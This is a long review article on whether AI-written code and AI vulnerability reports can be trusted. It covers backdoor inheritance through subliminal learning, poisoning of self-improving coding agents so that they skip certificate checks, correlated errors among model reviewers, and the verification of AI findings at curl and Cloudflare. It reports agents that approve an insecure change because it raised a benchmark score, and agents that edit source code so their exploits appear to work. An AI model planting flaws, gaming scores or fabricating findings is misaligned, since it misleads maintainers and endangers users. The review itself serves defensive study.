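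*T* can be slow, produce slow programs and lack most features, provided that it can compile *s*. It can have bugs, or even contain a different attack, as long as they don't affect this compilation. Wheeler contrasts this with having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson found in experiments that such programs tend to fail on the same inputs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Diverse double-compiling needs much less from the second program. Two compilers may well share a bug, but they are very unlikely to share a self-copying attack by accident. An attacker would have to get the same attack into both, and into any other compiler that someone uses to repeat the check.

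Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small compiler known to be corrupted. The method detected the corruption. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source.

### How well the comparison fits language models

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, describes the insecurity of AI agents as Thompson's attack "all over again". Raghavan and Schneier argue that an AI system cannot establish whether it has been corrupted, because any check it runs on itself relies on the parts that may be corrupted. Their main example is an agent whose stored conversation contains planted instructions. If the user asks for a summary, the instructions can persist in it. Deleting the stored conversation removes the instructions,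 although the agent also loses everything else in it, so this attack is milder than Thompson's and easier to remedy than a backdoor in a model's parameters.

The comparison fits best when one model does several jobs, such as writing a patch and then reviewing it. If the model is poisoned, whatever triggered the backdoor during the writing, such as the project the file belongs to, is still present during the review, so the model's approval is poor evidence that the patch is safe. The review can still catch accidental mistakes, since the untampered agents in the tests by Sun's team recognized most of their own flaws. An attacker would have to make the model approve the flaw as well as write it, just as Thompson had to alter the disassembler separately.

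Models now also write and filter training data for other models, and judge those models' answers during training (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*). A model that does this for its own successor is in much the same position as Thompson's compiler when it compiled the next version of itself.

But Wheeler's remedy does not carry over to AI models. It depends on two uncompromised processes giving identical results, whereas a model can answer the same request with two different patches that are both correct. A disagreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is compromised. The source code and the rules of the language determine what a compiled program must do, but no comparable text determines the correct fix for a bug.

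The closest equivalent would be to retrain the suspect model from its recorded training data on separate equipment and compare the parameters. Hardly anyone outside the developer has the data or the money, and small differences in how machines round numbers would usually prevent an exact match. The biggest problem is that even an exact match would show only that the model came from that data. If the data was poisoned, the rebuilt model would have the same backdoor. Reviewers can rule out a backdoor in a compiler's source code by reading it, but a large model is trained on more text than anyone could read.

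Thompson's attack stayed hidden because it was only in machine code. But a coding model writes source code, so any flaw it plants is in the patch, where a reviewer or a testing tool has a chance to find it.

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, argues that a model's parameters are even harder to inspect than machine code, and proposes replacing Wheeler's exact comparison with a statistical one. Several independently trained models answer the same request, and each answer gets a score based on how natural the other models find it. For an answer *c* made of the fragments *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, model *M* gives the score

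L(*c*, *M*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁, *M*),

which is the average log probability that *M* assigns to each fragment, given the ones before it. The system keeps the answer with the highest average score from the other models. If one model is compromised, the others should find its malicious code improbable and the system should discard it.

McDanel states two assumptions: that the models do not all share the same hidden weakness, and that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the answer. The second is hard to satisfy. Suppose a planted flaw takes up four of a function's 400 tokens, and the other models assign each of the four a probability about 150 times lower than that of the token they expected. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the average score falls by only 4 × 5/400, or 0.05. An unusual choice of variable names could easily lower it more. A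 common flaw might not lower the score at all, because models that often write the same flaw would assign it a high probability. McDanel reports no experiments, so the proposal remains untested.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Thompson's compiler passed on its attack every time. Models can also inherit unwanted behavior, but much less reliably. This happens most simply when a successor starts from the old model's parameters, since *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive further training. A model may also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait.

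Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student now often names the teacher's favorite animal when asked for its own, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

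The effect is mainly a risk between related models. Cloud's team found it only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in detail in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open-weight models, mostly from the Pythia series. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the animal, and the typical size of the increase in those cases.

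| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
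| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above what chance would produce, so using a different base model does not completely prevent the effect. It usually makes the effect very small, but there are rare exceptions. In one run between models with different starting parameters and data order, the increase was 61 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference. The teacher's preference shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can easily learn to predict those numbers by making the same shift, and it picks up the preference as a result. In another model, a shift in that direction has a different effect, so it helps less with predicting the numbers.

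Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a side effect of fine-tuning with small adapters. They found that it disappeared when they updated all of the student's parameters, and that it usually weakened or vanished if the student's standing instructions changed after training. Feng and colleagues found that after training on about 26,000 number lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. But they also found that full fine-tuning can pass on the preference with much more data, so the effect is not only an artifact of adapters. Adapters are also very common in practice, so the effect would be a concern even if it were limited to them.

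There is less evidence that models pass on dangerous traits than harmless ones, such as a liking for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher model passed on a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task, but the result depended heavily on the exact setup. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests, and found that it passed only weakly through the teacher's text. It passed much more strongly when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Developers often have those probabilities for their own models, while outsiders usually see only the text.

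A student model can also learn a backdoor without the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), the training examples contained the trigger. Llama and Gemma models learned one version of the backdoor almost as well from that data alone as with a teacher, but a smaller Qwen model needed the teacher. A developer who finds a backdoor in a student therefore can't assume it came from the teacher.

These experiments show that removing suspicious examples from a model's output does not make the rest safe for training a closely related model. However, none of them showed a tendency to write vulnerable code passing from one model to another through unrelated text.

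### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Some experimental coding agents improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model, including its instructions and tools, while the model stays the same. They attempt a set of test tasks, propose a change to that software, and build on the versions that score well. Commercial products are moving in this direction. For example, Claude Code now writes much of its own next version, although people review the changes.

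Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether an attacker who controlled only the test tasks could corrupt such an agent. They used three published systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. The poisoned tasks favored code that skips the certificate check, which confirms that a program has reached the real website and not an impostor. After several rounds of self-improvement, each agent answered ten ordinary tasks that didn't suggest skipping the check, three times each.

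| System | Model | Insecure answers after poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered instructions | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered instructions | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with altered instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in its only run |
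| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

Agents that improved themselves on clean versions of the tasks gave no insecure answers. The corrupted agents also skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 answers when the web connection was a small part of a larger job.

The attack did not always work. The researchers could corrupt the Darwin Gödel Machine only after changing its instructions, which originally asked for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. A real attacker in this position could not make that change. Even with the new instructions, gpt-oss-120b created an insecure tool in one run but never used it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its tools safe by default. The researchers also failed to introduce most of the other flaws they first tried, such as a missing access check, though two later attempts with different flaws partly succeeded. Unlike Thompson's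 attack, which worked every time because he controlled the compiler, this one depends on the model and on how its developers wrote the surrounding software.

Clean tasks did not repair a corrupted agent. After further rounds on the clean version of the benchmark, the three systems still gave 28 to 30 insecure answers out of 30. After rounds on a general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a task on certificate checks, they gave 27 to 30. Only tasks written to remove this specific flaw helped much, reducing the count to 8 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and to 0 for the other two. Only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. Writing those tasks required already knowing what the attacker had planted.

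SICA also checks its own work, using a committee of three AI reviewers that examines every proposed change. With Qwen3.5-397B, all three supported skipping the certificate check everywhere because it raised the score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. When the researchers added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems, it approved the change in the first round but rejected it in the next, and the answers were safe after that.

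Nobody had tampered with the model in any of these runs. The reviewers failed because they judged each change partly by a score that the attacker had corrupted. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving a security reviewer a veto that the score cannot override.

Each result comes from only one or two runs. Every task in the poisoned sets served the attack, so a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark might have less effect. The flaw was also obvious, and ordinary static analysis can detect a disabled certificate check however high the benchmark score.

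## Does checking with a different model help?

A second model catches some of the accidental mistakes that the first one misses, but usually fewer than its accuracy would suggest, because models tend to make the same mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether it would catch a planted flaw.

### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of the flaws in some code. If their misses are independent, 16% of the flaws get past both reviewers. If they always miss the same flaws, 40% do. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between, and the correlation coefficient ρ measures where, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones.

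To get a formula, give each reviewer a score of 1 for every flaw missed and 0 for every flaw caught. The average score is the miss rate *p*, and its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Both reviewers miss a flaw when the product of their scores is 1. By the definition of correlation, the average of that product is the product of the two averages plus ρ times the two standard deviations:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

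When the miss rates are equal, this simplifies to *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The second reviewer then catches a share (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of what the first one missed. For a miss rate of 40%:

| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the same formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims, using a probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to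 8.9%.

The benefit was so small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest would have happened anyway because both models were often wrong. Applying the formula to the example above, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of flaws that both reviewers miss from 24.6% to 22.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second reviewer that misses only 30% of flaws would reduce it to 20.1%. Using a more accurate second reviewer from the same family can therefore help more than switching to a different family with no gain in accuracy.

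Shared errors also varied much more across individual pairs of models than across family averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29%. An organization would learn more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking that the two models come from different companies.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. N-version programming, which Wheeler contrasted with diverse double-compiling, takes a majority vote among separately written programs. If the programs failed independently, the majority would very rarely be wrong.

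In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

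Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from programmers taking the same classes. Knight and Leveson thought it more likely that many people make the same mistakes on some parts of a problem. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight &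 Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory predicts, though it may still work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the same kind of entry test as the students' programs. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

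Many of the programs contained the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs sometimes failed, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

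Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, across all 17,296 possible trios. But one program with 10,469 failures inflated the first average, which would be about 173 without it. The median was zero for both single programs and trios, and the share with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for trios. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made and left the ones that several shared.

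Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems and discarded those that failed a few basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining solutions were completely correct when used singly. A majority vote of three solutions raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%.

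Those gains were only 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using different models therefore made voting much more effective, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. But no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair was 97% reliable, and one of its members, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was 98% reliable alone. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

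### Why agreement is weak evidence

When two models are both wrong about a question, they often give the same wrong answer, so a person comparing them sees no disagreement that would signal a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

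Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organization that chooses the two best models as reviewers may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Such close agreement is a good reason to ask a vendor whether its model is derived from another one.

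*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test, found even more agreement on wrong answers. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3% because the weaker models outvoted the stronger ones. The best single model was right on 90.5%. Legal questions are very different from code, but the results on the contest problems also support finding the best single model before adding others.

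Many of the claims that two models agree on can therefore be false. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on pairs of claims, one true and one false. On the three harder datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also found a way to detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers: if both models accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error. This check cannot detect the more worrying case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

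### Reviews by the same model and by another

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured reviews directly, whereas the experiments discussed so far measured how models write code or answer questions. The reviewers checked ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of this material, according to Song's logs. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

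Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 of the same errors. Two independent reviewers with those miss rates would have shared about 54. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses, so their weaknesses were partly different but far from independent.

It is hard to tell whether the mixed pair did better because the models were different or because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. A single review by GPT-5.4 found 64 of the 145 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews combined. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the ten pieces of code, Claude's reviews of its own work scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's, mainly because a larger share of Claude's findings were correct.

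Also, no raw output survives from Claude's reviews. Song excluded one set of self-reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and could not verify the remaining Claude records. The number of errors Claude found also varied between rounds, from 29 to 56. In the first round, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. The 14-point advantage is encouraging but could easily be too high.

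In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 difficult programming problems. Each then reviewed its own solutions and the other model's. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
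| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Review by a different model worked best for GPT-5.5's programs and worst for Claude's. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems and the better reviewer of both sets of programs, so the reviewer's ability explains the results more simply than any benefit from using a different model. The gap between the two reviews of GPT-5.5's programs was only six problems out of 116.

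As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failing programs but broke 13 that had worked. The reviewers could not run any code and had to return a complete program each time, so they could easily replace a working program with a broken one. A reviewer that only reports problems cannot overwrite working code.

### Evidence from real code review

Greptile, which sells AI code review, tested versions of the same two models on real projects. For *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests, half written with Claude Code and half with OpenAI's Codex, and had both models review all of them. GPT-5.5 found 62.0% of the serious bugs in Claude's code, and Claude found 60.0%. Of those in Codex's code, Claude found 53.7% and GPT-5.5 found 50.5%.

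This design is better than Song's at separating the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one, because a more capable reviewer would have done better on both sets of code. Each model did better on the other's code, but only by two or three percentage points, and Caridad gives no margin of error. Greptile has since built a feature that sends code to a model other than the one that wrote it, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

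*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (2026) found a much larger benefit in a study of one software team. It compared reviews by eight model versions from five providers on 18 pieces of the team's work. Of the 154 issues that people had confirmed, 56.5% were found by only one model. Adding a model from a second provider raised the share of issues found from 33.6% to 57.1%, and further providers added less.

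Part of that gain might have come from reviewing the code twice rather than from using a second provider. The study could not establish whether repeated reviews by one model find different issues. It also covers only one team, and its list of confirmed issues may leave out flaws that every model missed.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found more overlap between models. They gave five models 150 code changes, 100 with small artificial bugs and 50 from real bug fixes. Each model found about 70% of the security bugs, and no model found anything in 19 of the changes. Raj works for VibeOps, which makes an AI review tool.

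These models may have looked so similar because most of the artificial bugs were short, familiar mistakes such as SQL injection, which any good model is likely to recognize. The models did far worse on the real changes, where the best one's combined score for completeness and accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.07. If the flaws in a team's code depend on the details of its project, the team may therefore see more variation between reviewers, but also more flaws that all of them miss.

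### Using a second model against honest error

A second model is worth using to catch unintentional mistakes when missing a flaw would be worse than doing the extra review. The evidence favors choosing the best available reviewer first, then adding a different model of similar quality. A much weaker second model is likely to add false alarms, and it may make the code worse if it can rewrite it.

A team can estimate the benefit by testing both models on the same past flaws and counting how many each one misses and how many both miss. If each misses 40% and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, close to the figure in Song's experiment, the second model catches 42% of the flaws the first one missed. If their misses were independent, it would catch 60%. The second check is still useful, but 23% of all the flaws get past both models, so a clean result from both is not enough to approve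 important code.

Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement, because when one model reports a flaw and the other does not, a person can check that specific claim. A majority vote among several models would discard that report if only one of them noticed the flaw.

### Why these averages do not apply to tampering

An attacker chooses the cases in which a poisoned model fails. Suppose a backdoor always works when its trigger is present. In those cases, the poisoned model's failure rate *p*₁ is 1, and the formula reduces to

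P(both fail) = *p*₂.

When an attacker chooses the flaw, the correlation between two models' errors on ordinary tasks doesn't help predict whether the second model will catch it. The value of the check depends on how often the second model misses that particular flaw. If the second model belongs to the same family and has inherited the backdoor, it may miss the flaw every time.

A clean model from an unrelated family helps because the trigger has no effect on it. But it may still miss the flaw, since an attacker can choose a kind of flaw that many models overlook. Most of the flaws that CodeBreaker disguised to evade GPT-4 also evaded older models from two other developers.

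None of the review experiments by Song, Xiang's team, Caridad or Kumar's team included a tampered model, so they cannot show how large the advantage is. The closest evidence comes from the fabricated bug reports of Przymus and colleagues. Of the 51 attacks, 16 got past both o4-mini and Copilot. That is fewer than got past either tool alone, but more than the 11 or so expected if the tools' misses had been independent. But nobody had poisoned the repair model or either checker, and a poisoned model could plant flaws that are harder to notice than the ones those reports requested.

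## How can an AI-written vulnerability report be verified?

A vulnerability report can go wrong in several ways, which need different checks. If the flaw isn't real, a maintainer may spend hours finding that out. If the flaw is real but the explanation is wrong, a developer may change the wrong line and believe the flaw is fixed. If the model misses a flaw, or leaves it out because someone tampered with the model, there is no report to check.

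### What curl's maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, documented how AI-written reports changed during 2026. Curl's rewards for vulnerability reports attracted so many worthless reports, many of them invented by AI, that the project ended the rewards at the start of February. However, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference that winter that AI tools sometimes find flaws other tools have missed.

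By spring the worthless reports had almost stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reports that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that curl was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. Somebody still had to assess the other reports, about five in six, that described no vulnerability. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because many describe real problems. By late May more than one report arrived each day, and Stenberg spent nearly all day on them. The team took July off from vulnerability reports.

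A model's own confidence was a poor guide when Anthropic's Mythos scanned curl. The report curl received in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation explains, and the last was an ordinary bug.

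A larger batch arrived in November, when Anthropic's scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

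So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real defect, but only 11% described a vulnerability. This difference helps explain why Anthropic's accuracy figures look so much better than curl's. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

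In September, the same scanner had found a much more serious flaw that could, under conditions that are hard to meet, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. This was the first flaw since 2023 that the curl project rated high severity. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

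A developer who repairs a flaw relies on the report's account of its root cause. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how often that account is wrong when the verdict is right in *Beyond True or False*. They gave ten models 114 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities, along with the repaired versions, and asked whether each was vulnerable and why. They ran every test with and without a hint naming the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with a human-verified root cause.

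Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it. The models gave only 2,280 answers about vulnerable code, so some of the correct verdicts must have been that code was safe. The share of wrong explanations among correct reports of a flaw could therefore be higher than 30.3%.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a call to sprintf, which writes formatted text into memory. The real flaw was a call to strncpy, a copying function, which read past the end of a block of memory. The model had praised that call as "good practice". A developer who trusted the explanation would probably have changed the sprintf line and left the flaw in place. A sanitizer test would probably have exposed the mistake by reporting an illegal read at strncpy.

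The models' explanations also depended heavily on superficial features of the code. Lu's team changed details such as variable names in 100 small test programs without changing what the programs did. The models' average score for correct reasoning fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100 without the hint, and from 62 to 48 with it.

People checked 400 of GPT-5's judgments and found that 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong, so the 30.3% figure may be slightly too high. The models are also old, and some are very small, but without the hint even Grok-4, one of the strongest, gave wrong explanations for 30.5% of its correct verdicts.

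### Searching whole projects

Lu's models examined code the researchers had already selected. Finding flaws in a complete project is harder, because the model also has to decide where to look. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran tools on projects containing 265 known vulnerabilities and counted how many each tool found. They also ran the tools on 24 current open-source projects or modules and estimated how many of the warnings were false. The table compares two general coding agents with CodeQL, a static analysis tool.

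| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | False warnings in current projects |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 165 of 265 (62%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 192 of 265 (72%) | 103 of 131 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 704 of 829 sampled (85%) |

Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities than Codex, but in the current projects it produced fewer real warnings (28 against 35) and far more false ones. Codex checked more, using a tool such as a search or a command about 32 times per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. Five more specialized AI tools mostly did worse than either agent, and for most of them, more than 90% of the warnings on the current projects were false.

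Many false warnings came from reading too little of the program. In one case, Claude Code reported a memory leak because a function could return early without freeing some memory, but the function's caller freed it afterwards. Someone who read only the function and the report would have found the warning convincing.

The agents missed vulnerabilities for a similar reason. They often failed to recognize a project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, or did not examine every place that used them. When the researchers supplied a list of those functions, the share of known memory leaks found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code.

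Codex classified the warnings in the current projects as real or false, including its own. People rechecked 621 of these decisions and agreed with 94%. For each tool in each project, they checked up to five warnings that Codex had classified as real and five it had classified as false. Codex never produced more than six warnings in a project, so this check should have covered most of its decisions about its own warnings. Stronger models have since replaced those used in both agents, and current rates are probably better.

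### How Cloudflare filters its findings

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Project Glasswing, describes in detail how it checks vulnerabilities reported by AI in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Its system scans 128 of the company's code repositories. AI agents called Hunters look for flaws, and every finding has to pass a series of checks before an engineer sees it.

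A Hunter must first state its threat model: who the attacker is, and what security boundary the attack crosses or what assumption it breaks. This removes empty findings, such as a warning that a user with permission to write to a database can write to the database.

The Hunter must also supply a proof-of-concept test that works on the original code. Cloudflare requires the original code because an agent would edit the source to make its exploit work, then report the bug it had created. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof of concept as fake.

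Ordinary software, with no model involved, then confirms that the files and paths cited in the report exist and that the test and proposed patch are valid code. Next, a separate agent, the Validator, tries to disprove the finding. It cannot file findings of its own. Cloudflare separated hunting from validation because a Hunter that checks its own work will confidently approve all of it.

Surviving findings go to a second system that runs on a different model. This system merges duplicates, checks that each flaw still exists in the latest code, and uses records of how Cloudflare configures its services to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice.

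By June 2026 the Hunters had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 passed the first system. Findings from another source brought the total to 13,841. The second system then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that posed little risk or belonged to other repositories, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on.

Cloudflare does not report how many of those 7,245 its engineers agreed with, so the figures show how much the system removes but not how accurate it is. The share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes this to the Hunters having better background information, but a Validator that had become too lenient would also reject fewer findings.

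### What running the code can settle

Only some of Cloudflare's checks are independent of a model's judgment.

| Check | What decides the result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | A model's judgment | The attacker described may be unrealistic |
| Proof of concept on untouched code | Running code | The behavior may be real but harmless |
| Cited files exist; test and patch are valid code | Ordinary software | The report may misdescribe a file that exists |
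| Attempt to disprove the finding | A model's judgment | The Validator may accept a false finding or reject a real one |
| Triage by a different model | A model's judgment, using company records | The second model may make the same mistake as the first |

The proof of concept is the most useful of these when the model may be compromised, but someone still has to read the test to check that it demonstrates what the report claims. One of Cloudflare's agents wrote a test that proved only that exec() executes its input, which is what the function is meant to do. A proof of concept from a compromised model could itself be harmful, so it should run on an isolated machine.

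How much of the program the test runs also matters. In Cloudflare's example, a Hunter compiles a thirty-line loop and shows, with memory checks switched on, that the loop reads from the wrong place in memory. This is strong evidence of a mistake in the loop, but the complete program might reject the dangerous input before it reaches the loop.

Running code cannot show whether a bug is a vulnerability. The November findings sent to curl came with programs that reproduced them, but 36 of the 45 were bugs and not vulnerabilities. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on what the software is meant to guarantee its users and what an attacker could realistically do. Cloudflare relies on models to make this judgment. It describes its second model as an unbiased third party, which is too generous because models often make the same mistakes as each other.

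*AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the software auditing company SRLabs, recommends a similar but looser rule. Before anyone works on a finding, it should come with an input that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument showing how untrusted input could reach the dangerous operation. The third option allows reports of real flaws that are hard to reproduce, but someone has to judge the argument.

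Cloudflare's stricter rule risks losing such flaws, because a real flaw can remain unconfirmed if nobody provides the equipment needed to test it. Its agents can request this equipment, and had done so 25,472 times. One agent needed a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm its finding.

### Flaws that no report mentions

Missed vulnerabilities are a harder problem than false reports. A maintainer can test a false report on its own, but knowing what a search missed would require a complete list of the flaws in the code, which doesn't exist. Cloudflare therefore does not claim a miss rate for its system.

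There is plenty of evidence that searches miss many bugs. Cloudflare found that a single run of its original tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs caught together, and that these tended to be the simpler ones. Repeated runs of the full system still find new bugs.

In another example, the Mythos scan of curl in early May found one vulnerability. By mid-June, the project had 18 to announce with its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Projects normally announce vulnerabilities only in code they have released, and curl's previous release came out in late April, before the scan. Most of the other 17 were therefore probably in the code that Mythos examined.

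A search can also fail without anyone noticing. AI providers sometimes return an error message as if it were the model's answer, and a system that doesn't detect the error will record the failed search as a successful one with no findings. Cloudflare now automatically repeats any search that ends with no findings.

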